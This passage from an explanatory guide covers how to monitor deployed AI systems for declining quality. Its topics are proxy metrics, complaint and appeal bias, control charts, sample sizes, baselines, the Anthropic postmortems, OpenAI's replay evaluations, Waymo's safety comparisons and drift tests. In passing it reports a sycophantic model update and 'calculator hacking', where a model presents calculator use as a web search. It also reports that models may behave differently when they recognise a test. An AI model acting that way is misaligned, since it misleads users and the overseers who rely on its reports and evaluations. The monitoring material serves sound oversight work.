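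The score doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the shortcut. Chen and colleagues checked eight of the March answers by hand and found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct. Narayanan and Kapoor interpreted similar answers differently, because the model listed the divisors to try and then wrote that none worked, without showing any division. Both sides agree that the behaviour changed. The June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and the average answer length fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June.

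Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 50 easy programming problems and asked for code only. The share of answers that ran as delivered and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that aren't valid code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test penalised formatting meant to be helpful and never checked whether the code itself was correct. In a later version of the study, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text before testing, and the pass rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. Which result matters depends on the target behaviour, because the June version was worse for a company whose software runs the output automatically but better for a programmer who copies code out of a chat window.

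Formatting also affected a test of questions that require several searches, but in the opposite direction. Exact matches with the expected answer rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one of the March failures, GPT-4 had found the right answer but presented it in a format that the surrounding software couldn't process.

In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) named construct validity as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models, along with contamination, where a model has already seen the test questions in training, and sensitivity to prompt wording. The refund assistant's operator could easily repeat the mistake with the primes. If the operator replays 500 requests that all deserve a refund, an assistant that approves everything will get a perfect score. The set also needs requests that don't qualify under the policy, including some that a reviewer can't decide by a shortcut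 such as checking the purchase date.

Providers still change hosted models without notice, but detecting these changes has become much cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to possible first words or word fragments of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so they average several requests from each of two dates and measure the difference between the averages. They then repeatedly pool the results and split them at random to see how often chance alone gives a difference that large.

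The method could detect a single step of additional training in small open models that the researchers had altered on purpose. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a 100-question algebra test. The team then checked 189 model endpoints, the addresses where providers offer their models, every hour for more than four months. It found 0.8 to 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at six of the ten providers.

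Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the output text. It searches for inputs where a tiny change to the model greatly alters the replies, then monitors the replies to those inputs. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses a related problem with a low-cost test of whether a reseller is supplying the model it advertises.

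Such methods are a valid measure of whether a model has changed, but not of whether it has become worse. An operator can't tell from a model's reply to the letter "x" how it handles refunds, but can still use a detected change as a signal to rerun the tests that check this.

### Complaints and appeals

Complaints come from real customers with real problems, so they seem closer to the harm than any test question. But the operator only sees the failures that somebody reports:

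complaints = wrongful denials × share of wrongful denials that lead to a complaint.

| Situation at the refund company | Wrongful denials per week | Share that lead to a complaint | Complaints per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 1,400 | 10% | 140 |
| The company adds a "report a problem" button | 1,400 | 20% | 280 |
| A faulty update denies more refunds and calls each decision final | 2,800 | 5% | 140 |

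The button doubles the number of complaints although the assistant is no worse, while the faulty update doubles the harm without changing the number of complaints. A manager who watched only the last column would investigate the button and miss the update.

Appeals can also mislead, because people who appeal differ from those who don't. Every week the assistant refuses 4,200 refunds, 1,400 of them wrongly. Suppose 10% of the wrongly refused customers appeal, but only 2% of the rightly refused, most of whom know they missed the deadline. The company then gets 140 justified appeals and 56 unjustified ones, and overturns 71% of the total. That is more than double the true error rate, which is 33% of refusals. If the company made appealing easier and more people with hopeless cases tried, the overturn rate would fall and the assistant would seem to have improved.

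Reporting also varies between groups. Customers who write in a second language may complain less, so a fault that mainly affects them may produce few complaints. When authorities do the recording, they can over-record problems in some groups. Obermeyer and colleagues mention policing software that predicts measured crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch certain groups.

An operator can estimate the reporting rate by having reviewers label a random sample of refusals and then checking which of the wrongly refused customers complained. A sample of 300 refusals would contain about 100 wrongful ones. If 10 of those led to a complaint, the true reporting rate is probably between 5% and 18%. A week with 140 complaints could then have anywhere from about 800 to 2,800 wrongful refusals. That range is too wide for a weekly alarm, but it does show that only a small minority of wrongful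 refusals lead to complaints.

### A group inside the average

Suppose 1% of the assistant's conversations are in Polish and an update makes it misread the dates that Polish customers give. Wrongful denials in this group rise from 0.2% to 5% of conversations, or from 2 a day to 50. The overall rate becomes

0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.248%.

The overall failure rate on the dashboard rises from 0.20% to about 0.25%, far below the tolerated 0.4%. It would exceed that limit only if the Polish failure rate passed 20%.

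Labelling a random sample doesn't solve the problem, because reviewers who read 1,000 random conversations would expect to find 2 wrongful denials before the update and about 2.5 after it. If they read 1,000 conversations in Polish instead, which is one day's worth, they would expect 2 before and 50 after. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which groups to report separately. Good candidates are groups with different refund rules, groups the assistant handles differently (because of language, for instance) and groups that lose more when it fails. Each added group is another chance of a false alarm, so the list has to be limited. Naveed and colleagues found that subgroup checks come mainly from academic work and appear less in the practitioner literature.

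An average can also stay nearly constant while the errors move from some cases to others. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Chen and colleagues found that the accuracy of GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, fell by only 0.8 percentage points between March and June 2023, yet 27.9% of its answers changed. Some of these changes were chance, because the same version can answer the same question differently. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 an opinion survey twice, 3% to 7% of its answers differed. The other changes came from the update, which corrected some old mistakes and introduced new ones. Customers of the refund assistant would experience such an update as a new failure even if the overall error rate stayed the same.

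### What optimising a proxy does to the monitor

Imagine that the company's engineers want fewer complaints and try out three versions of the assistant's instructions.

| Version | Wrongful denials per week | Share that lead to a complaint | Complaints per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1,400 | 10% | 140 |
| Checks the policy more carefully | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Refuses more firmly and politely | 1,800 | 4% | 72 |

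They pick the third version, which has the fewest complaints but the most wrongful denials. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A proxy can improve because the harm shrinks or because the link between the harm and the proxy weakens. Anyone who selects on the proxy alone rewards both, and the second is often easier to achieve.

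The choice also makes the monitor less sensitive. An alarm set at 280 complaints a week used to go off at 2,800 wrongful denials, the most the company tolerates. With the new version, it doesn't go off until there are 7,000.

The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is an extreme case, because its developer had trained it to predict spending, so a check against spending found almost nothing wrong. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 also scored well with users after the company had given their short-term feedback too much weight. An operator can reduce this problem by keeping at least one metric out of training, version selection and staff bonuses. Reviewers' labels on a random sample of conversations suit this purpose, because an assistant can't lower the number of failures they find by talking customers out of complaining. Reviewers can still err, and the metric will gradually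 become less reliable if engineers use it to choose among dozens of versions.

### Validating a proxy

Nobody can label 100,000 conversations a day, so operators must either use an imperfect proxy and measure how good it is, or have no monitor at all. A few hundred labels are often too few to track a rare failure week by week, but enough to check whether a proxy that covers all the traffic can be trusted at all. Naveed and colleagues recommend labelling some flagged and some unflagged cases, reporting agreement, false positives and false negatives, and recalibrating as the system changes.

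A new proxy for wrongful denials could be the number of customers who ask for a human agent after a refusal. Of the 4,200 refusals in a normal week, 1,540 are followed by such a request (flagged) and 2,660 are not (unflagged). Reviewers label 200 of each and find 127 wrongful refusals in the flagged sample and 32 in the unflagged one. Scaled up to the whole week, that is about 978 wrongful refusals among the flagged cases and 426 among the unflagged, so the proxy has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 20%. Calculating sensitivity directly from the samples would give 127 of 159, or 80%, which is too high because each unflagged case in the sample represents more refusals than each flagged one.

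Overall agreement across all conversations would be a poor substitute for these two figures, as it is when comparing two reviewers on rare cases. The operator should also label some refund requests that the logs don't record as refusals, to find any customers who gave up when the assistant demanded an unnecessary receipt.

These results describe a normal week, but a proxy can behave differently when the system fails. Suppose a faulty update doubles the number of wrongful refusals and makes the system tell customers that human staff can't change the decision.

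| | Normal week | Week with the faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| Share followed by a request for a human | 70% | 30% |
| Rightful refusals | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Share followed by a request for a human | 20% | 20% |
| Total requests for a human after a refusal | 1,540 | 1,400 |

The harm doubles while the proxy falls. The operator could not have learned this from labels from normal weeks, however many, so they also need known failure cases.

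The operator also needs to check the proxy in each important group. A random sample of 400 refusals would contain about four from the Polish customers. If reviewers instead read every refusal in Polish from a five-week period, they would have about 210, roughly a third of them wrongful. They might find that only 25% of the wrongly refused Polish customers ask for a human, perhaps because these customers expect the staff to speak only English. The operator would then know that it can't use the proxy for this group and could regularly label a sample of the group's conversations instead.

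These figures apply only to one version of the system. A new model, a change to the assistant's instructions, a different refund policy or a redesigned help page can alter how often wronged customers ask for a human. The operator has to repeat the validation after every such change, including unannounced changes to a hosted model. At three minutes per conversation, labelling 400 conversations takes a reviewer 20 hours.

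## Baselines: what the current figure is compared with

Suppose the refund assistant's operator has a validated metric, and this week it shows wrongful denials in 0.25% of conversations. That is higher than last month's 0.2%, lower than the 0.3% of the model the company used last year, and far lower than the 1% of callers whom the old call centre wrongly turned away. The operator has to decide which of these comparisons should trigger an alarm. Most baselines fall into five types.

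| Baseline | What a comparison can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Results on a pre-release test set | The live system does worse than it did in testing | Failures on requests unlike those in the test set |
| A trailing window, such as the previous four weeks | Sudden changes | Slow decline, and faults that have lasted longer than the window |
| The previous version | Damage done by an update | Faults that both versions share, and small losses that add up over many updates |
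| A concurrent control group, whose members randomly get a different version at the same time | The effect of an update, separated from changes in the outside world | Faults in anything that both groups use |
| The human or older process that the system replaced | Whether people are better off with the system | Failures that nobody recorded under the old process |

A pre-release test set is often the only baseline available on the first day. But if the refund assistant gets 99.9% of test requests right and 99% of real ones, the operator can't tell whether the assistant has got worse or real requests are harder. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* warns that performance in operation may differ from the thresholds for release, and advises operators to collect production data over a representative period that includes busy hours,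 quiet hours and seasonal changes.

Comparing an update with the previous version's past record has a similar problem if the world changes at the same time. Suppose the operator updates the assistant on 26 December, just as gift returns begin, and the failure rate doubles to 0.4% of conversations. If a random tenth of customers had stayed on the old version as a control group, the operator could check whether their failure rate had doubled too. If it had, the update probably wasn't the cause. A control group wouldn't help if both versions consulted the same corrupted copy of the refund policy, because the error would affect both groups equally. The comparison also takes time, because the operator needs about 11,700 labelled conversations from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.2% to 0.4%.

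### How a moving baseline hides slow decline

Imagine that the company keeps adding products whose return rules the assistant doesn't know, so wrongful denials grow by 1% a week. The growth is relative, which means the rate goes from 0.2% to 0.202% of conversations in the first week. After a year, it is

0.2% × 1.01⁵² = 0.336%,

a rise of 68%. An operator who compares each week with the average of the four weeks before it will see a rise of only about 2.5% each time. If reviewers label 5,000 conversations a day, they find about 70 wrongful denials in a normal week, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by 8. The 2.5% amounts to two or three cases. Even if reviewers labelled every conversation, the weekly rise would be about 35 cases and the typical chance variation 37.

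The decline is easy to see against a fixed baseline. If the operator keeps the first month's average as the baseline, reviewers at the end of the year find about 117 cases a week instead of 70, a difference of more than five times the typical chance variation. But a fixed baseline goes out of date when the refund policy or the mix of requests changes, and somebody then has to reset it. A hurried reset can build a year of decline into the new baseline, so it helps to keep the old one and record the reason for the change.

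A trailing window also eventually hides sudden faults that nobody repairs. If an update doubles the failure rate overnight, the operator will see a clear jump the next day. Four weeks later, the window contains only days at the doubled rate, so the comparison looks normal again even though 400 customers a day still leave without their refund.

An operator that compares each version only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. Ten updates that each lower a benchmark score by half a percentage point may all pass this comparison, although together they lower it by five points. The operator can guard against this by also comparing every new version with a fixed earlier version.

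### Control charts

A control chart plots a metric over time, with limits that mark its normal range. Factories have used these charts since the 1920s, and AWS recommends them for detecting drift in AI systems.

Using a control chart takes two phases. In the first, the refund assistant's operator measures normal variation over, say, 60 days. The operator investigates unusual days, removes those with a known cause such as an outage, and calculates the average and the limits from the rest. In the second, the operator compares each new day with those fixed limits. The first phase needs care because a fault already present during those 60 days becomes part of the baseline.

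By convention, the limits lie three standard deviations (three sigma) from the average. With an average failure rate p of 0.2% and n = 5,000 labelled conversations a day, the upper limit is

p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.2% + 3 × 0.063% = 0.39%.

Reviewers expect to find 10 wrongful denials on a normal day, and the chart signals at 20 or more. If the failure rate doubles, they expect to find 20, so the chart signals on only about 53% of days. If the fault persists, there is a 10% chance that the chart gives no signal for three days in a row. False alarms occur on about one normal day in 290.

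Pooling a week's labels lowers the upper limit to 0.27% and makes a doubled failure rate almost certain to cross it, but can mean waiting up to a week. At three minutes per conversation, 5,000 labels a day take 250 hours of reviewing. Labelling 1,000 a day takes only 50 hours, but the upper limit rises to 0.62%, and a doubled failure rate crosses it on only 11% of days.

The formula for the limits assumes that the failure rate is constant and only the sample varies, but real rates often change from week to week. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. In the median category, the rate varied more while one model version was in use than between that version and the next, although the largest changes came between versions. Part of the variation may come from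 changes OpenAI made to the system prompt while a version was live.

If the refund assistant's daily rates in the first phase have a standard deviation of 0.1% instead of the calculated 0.063%, the upper limit should be 0.5%. An operator who skipped the first phase and relied on the formula would get several times as many false alarms, and might respond by loosening the limits until nothing crossed them.

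### How many cases it takes to see a drop

Operators often compare versions on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Suppose the old version solves 70% of the tasks and the operator wants to detect a fall to 67%. Each version gets its own random sample of n cases. The usual requirements are a 5% two-sided test, meaning that two equally good versions will appear to differ only 5% of the time, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. These requirements correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the approximate formula

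n ≈ 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where p is the old success rate and d the drop. Here that gives

n ≈ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 7.84 / 0.03² ≈ 3,660 cases per version.

The formula uses the old version's variance for both versions. Accounting for the new version's slightly larger variance raises the answer to about 3,760 cases per version. The formula divides by the square of the drop, so it gives nine times as many cases for a one-point fall as for a three-point fall, about 32,900 per version. With 500 cases per version, the operator would detect the three-point fall only about 18% of the time.

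The cases also have to be independent. If 3,660 questions are about the same 50 customer orders, an assistant that misreads one order may get 70 questions wrong at once, so the sample contains much less information than 3,660 independent questions would.

The operator can often manage with fewer cases by giving both versions the same ones. Suppose both versions attempt the same 1,000 tasks, and the new version fails at 60 that the old one solved but solves 30 that the old one failed. The net fall is again three points. The other 910 tasks, with the same result both times, add no noise to the difference. The number of tasks needed is then roughly

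n ≈ (share of tasks whose result changed) × 7.84 / d² = 0.09 × 7.84 / 0.03² ≈ 780.

The number of tasks that pairing saves depends on how many results change between the two versions. If 20% changed, the operator would need about 1,740 tasks. If the two versions' results on a given task were unrelated, 43% would change, and pairing would save nothing. Some results change by chance alone, as some of GPT-3.5's answers did when it took the same survey twice.

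### Three faults in August 2025

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

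| Fault | Began | Traffic affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, rising to 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4; no share given | 2 September |
| Compiler bug in choosing the next word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly also Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; no share given | From 4 September |

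The routing fault sent ordinary requests to servers set up for extremely long ones. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced the load between servers greatly increased the number of misrouted requests, and the worst hour came on 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones in the conversation tended to go there too. Around 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was much rarer on other companies' clouds. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

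The corrupted output came from a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or made obvious syntax errors in code.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picks one of the likelier ones. The history of the compiler bug goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic added a workaround because its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token. In August 2025, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed another bug, in which a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. The failures depended on such things as how many requests the chips were processing together and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could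 work once and fail the next time.

Before releasing changes, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and tried each change on a small "canary" group. None of this revealed the faults. Anthropic says that its evaluations were too noisy and did not capture the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

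As with the refund assistant's Polish customers, an overall average would have hidden most of the damage. Suppose, for illustration, that a misrouted request had a 60% chance of success instead of 70%. If 0.8% of traffic were misrouted, the overall success rate would fall by 0.08 percentage points, and detecting the fall would take over five million independent cases both before and after the change. At 16% of traffic, the rate would fall by 1.6 points, and detecting that would still take about 12,900 cases in each period. An operator who compared requests on the two types of server at the same time would be looking for the full ten-point difference, and would need only about 330 requests from each type.

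Anthropic corrected the routing, rolled back the other two changes and switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens, which was slightly less efficient. It added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy.

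### Three changes in spring 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic investigated complaints about Claude Code and again found three overlapping causes. This time all three were in the product built around the models, and customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, does not give the share of traffic each change affected.

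On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting, some users had waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits, and the company judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users disagreed, and most stayed on the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. The company reversed the change on 7 April. Its evaluations had found the decline, but it had misjudged how much of it users would tolerate, so better statistics would not have prevented the mistake.

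On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper and faster to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful, repeated itself and used its tools oddly. The deletions also stopped the cache from reducing the cost of repeated requests, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

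The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several layers of automated tests and "dogfooding", the practice of having employees use the company's own product. It appeared only in sessions that had gone stale. Two unrelated experiments made it even harder to reproduce: one ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. It took Anthropic more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and the fix followed on 10 April. (A newer Claude model later found the bug when Anthropic had it review the code.)

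When Anthropic released its new model Opus 4.7 on 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. The company does not say whether the 3% is in percentage points or relative to the earlier score. From a score of 70%, a relative fall of 3% would be 2.1 points, and detecting it would take about 7,500 cases per version if each version were tested on different cases.

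Employees were a poor baseline for customers because many used a different build of Claude Code. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the exact public version. It also promised to run a broad suite of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to test the effect of individual lines in the prompt. Changes that might make the model less capable will get a longer trial, more evaluations and a gradual release.

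InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching before it made changes to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms match the three causes well. A record like this can serve as a baseline for behaviour that a benchmark of final answers doesn't measure.

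### Replaying real conversations

Anthropic's evaluations missed faults that users ran into, so test tasks may not closely resemble real use. Developers usually write test prompts themselves, have a model generate them, or pick real prompts that an earlier model failed on. Such prompts are useful for stress-testing a model but misrepresent ordinary traffic.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes several causes of the distortion. Test authors cover only the problems they have thought of, and they select difficult cases, as OpenAI did for its mental-health tests. Models can also often recognise a test and may behave differently in one. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 99% to 100% of those from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real use.

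OpenAI's alternative, presented in December 2025 as "production evaluations", is to replay real conversations through a new model before release. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data and removes identifying details. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply. An LLM judge then labels the replies for each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the developer applies the same judge to live traffic to check how well the replayed conversations forecast the model's behaviour.

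OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports an early use of the method. The estimate, based on replayed conversations from the previous model, GPT-5.2, was that about 47 in 100,000 of the new model's replies (0.0466%) would break the harassment policy. Williams and colleagues later found 63 in 100,000 in their sample of live traffic.

The full study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four successive models. It compared the replays with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, failures on the challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. In live traffic, the rate fell from 35 to 20 per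 100,000 replies, and the replays had predicted a fall. The failure rate on the challenging prompts was also a poor guide to the level in live traffic, since GPT-5.1 failed about 200 times as often on those prompts.

The previous version's live failure rate was a much stronger baseline. For GPT-5.4, the replays gave the better forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was no better than that of assuming no change. They did better mainly where the failure rate changed, with the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where it moved by a factor of at least 1.5. An operator who expects a minor update to change little may therefore do well with the old rate as a baseline, but it cannot predict which behaviour an update will disrupt.

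The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and some were much worse. The replays predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the replay software and the live system. They had revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the live results, to include improvements to the replay software.

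OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. Wrongful refund denials are common enough to measure, at one in 500 conversations. The refund assistant's operator could replay last week's refund requests through both the old and the new version to get paired cases from real traffic. But each replay covers only one reply, so it wouldn't show whether a customer who protested would have got her money two messages later. The operator would also be testing the new version on last week's requests, and a new return policy or a change in how people use the assistant could make next week's requests quite different.

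### Robotaxis and human drivers

For a system that takes over a human job, the most natural baseline is how well people did it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, regularly updates such a comparison. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares how often they were in a serious crash, whoever was at fault, with the rate for human drivers.

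| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

There was no ready-made figure for human drivers on these streets, so Waymo's researchers calculated one from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They included only passenger vehicles on the types of road that the taxis use, which excluded freeways. Crashes are more common in dense parts of a city, where Waymo does much of its driving, so the researchers weighted each area by Waymo's mileage there.

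The comparison also had to use the same unit on both sides. A crash between two human drivers involves two crashed vehicles, and police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average. Waymo's figure is the number of its own vehicles that crash per mile, so the human benchmark has to be crashed vehicles per mile too. Using crashes per mile instead would nearly halve the human rate and make Waymo look much worse.

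Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury to the federal government, whereas human drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. The researchers corrected the injury benchmark for this underreporting. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles and Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%, so the overall conclusion would still hold. The other two benchmarks have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

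The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a result better than the average doesn't show that the taxis are safer than a sober, attentive person. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day. Waymo did the analysis itself, but with published data and a peer-reviewed method, so outsiders can check it. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an article from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, reports that other companies don't disclose how many driverless miles they drive. Outsiders therefore can't run the same check on those companies.

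While the crash figures looked good, Waymo's cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. On 22 September 2025, one passed a bus in Atlanta that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation in October. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* reports that the Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its own buses. The district found that Waymo's cars had illegally passed them 20 times since the school year began in August.

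Waymo tried to fix the problem several times. In a letter of 5 November, it told the district that software updates had dealt with the matter, but the district's lawyer said that five of the violations came after the letter (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). The company updated the software again on 17 November and said it believed that its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). On 10 December, it notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

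One of the incidents, on 12 January, shows why none of this affected the crash comparison. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs it. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt and no airbag went off, so the event doesn't count in any row of the crash table. The rate of injury crashes in Austin is 84% below the human benchmark, and it would be the same if the cars had stopped for every bus.

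The comparison was also unsuited to finding a fault in a particular release. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall concerned software that Waymo began to release on 20 August 2025. The crash figures, however, combine all the driverless miles the company has ever driven. Waymo pools the releases because splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes for a reliable comparison, and it uses a separate process to decide whether a release is safe enough.

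Five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January, so human drivers are an imperfect standard. Testing the claim that Waymo's cars do better than people at school buses requires knowing how often each meets a stopped bus and how often each fails to stop. The cameras on the buses' stop arms record the vehicles that fail to stop, but not the number that stop as required. Even with both numbers, the human rate might be the wrong baseline, because Texas law requires every driver to stop.

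## Detecting change in inputs and outputs

Most of the comparisons so far need labels, because somebody has to establish which replies were wrong. The refund assistant's operator can label a few thousand of the day's 100,000 conversations, but it has the text of all of them. Drift detection needs no labels because it only compares this week's requests and replies with last month's.

### Four ways to compare two samples

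Each of the four main methods measures how much a sample from the current period differs from a sample from a baseline period.

The population stability index (PSI) compares the shares of cases in a set of categories. If pᵢ is a category's old share and qᵢ its new one, then

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

Suppose the topics of the assistant's conversations change like this:

| Topic | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new / old) | Contribution |
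|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 50% | 40% | −0.1 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Products | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refunds | 20% | 30% | +0.1 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The contributions add up to 0.063. The customary warning threshold is 0.1, so the index gives no warning even though refund requests have risen by half. It is also insensitive to changes in small groups, and would stay below 0.1 if the share of Polish conversations rose from 1% to 6%. Small samples can cause false alarms, because with ten categories and 100 cases per sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.2. The result also depends on how the analyst defines the categories, and the index can't be calculated if one of them is empty.

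The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test is for a single numerical variable, such as the length of a customer's message. Let F(z) be the share of messages with at most z words. The test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new shares at any length:

D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

If 50% of the old messages and 58% of the new ones have at most 40 words, and the gap is no larger at any other length, D is 0.08. The test converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing has changed. The test handles one variable at a time, so it misses changes in how variables combine, such as when long messages used to be about deliveries and are now about refunds. A change that affects 1% of the traffic can move D by at most 0.01, and detecting a gap of that size takes about 37,000 cases per sample. Dolin and colleagues suggest the related Anderson-Darling test when shifts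 in rare events matter.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works on whole images, texts or lists of numbers. The analyst chooses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two cases are, and calculates

MMD² = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

If the averages are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.12. To check whether chance could explain this value, the analyst compares it with the values from many random splits of the pooled samples. The test can detect only changes that the kernel responds to. It also compares every pair of cases, about 2 million pairs for two samples of 1,000 and 20 billion for two full days of the assistant's conversations.

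The last method trains a classifier to tell old data from new. The analyst trains it on half of each sample and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, it can only guess, so its accuracy should be close to 50%. An accuracy of 54% on 1,000 test cases is

(0.54 − 0.50) / √(0.25 / 1,000) ≈ 2.5

standard errors above chance, which is fairly strong evidence of change. The classifier also picks out the cases most typical of the new data, and an engineer can read those. But it uses up half of the data in training, and it may succeed for a trivial reason, such as customers mentioning this month's date.

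### Statistical significance and practical importance

For two samples of n cases each, the KS test signals a change at the 5% level if D exceeds roughly

1.36 × √(2 / n).

With 500 cases per sample, the critical distance is about 0.086, so the test would miss the shift in message length from 50% to 58%. With a million cases per sample, which the refund assistant collects in ten days, the critical distance falls to 0.0019. A shift from 50% to 50.2% would then be statistically significant, and ordinary seasonal variation would set off the alarm constantly.

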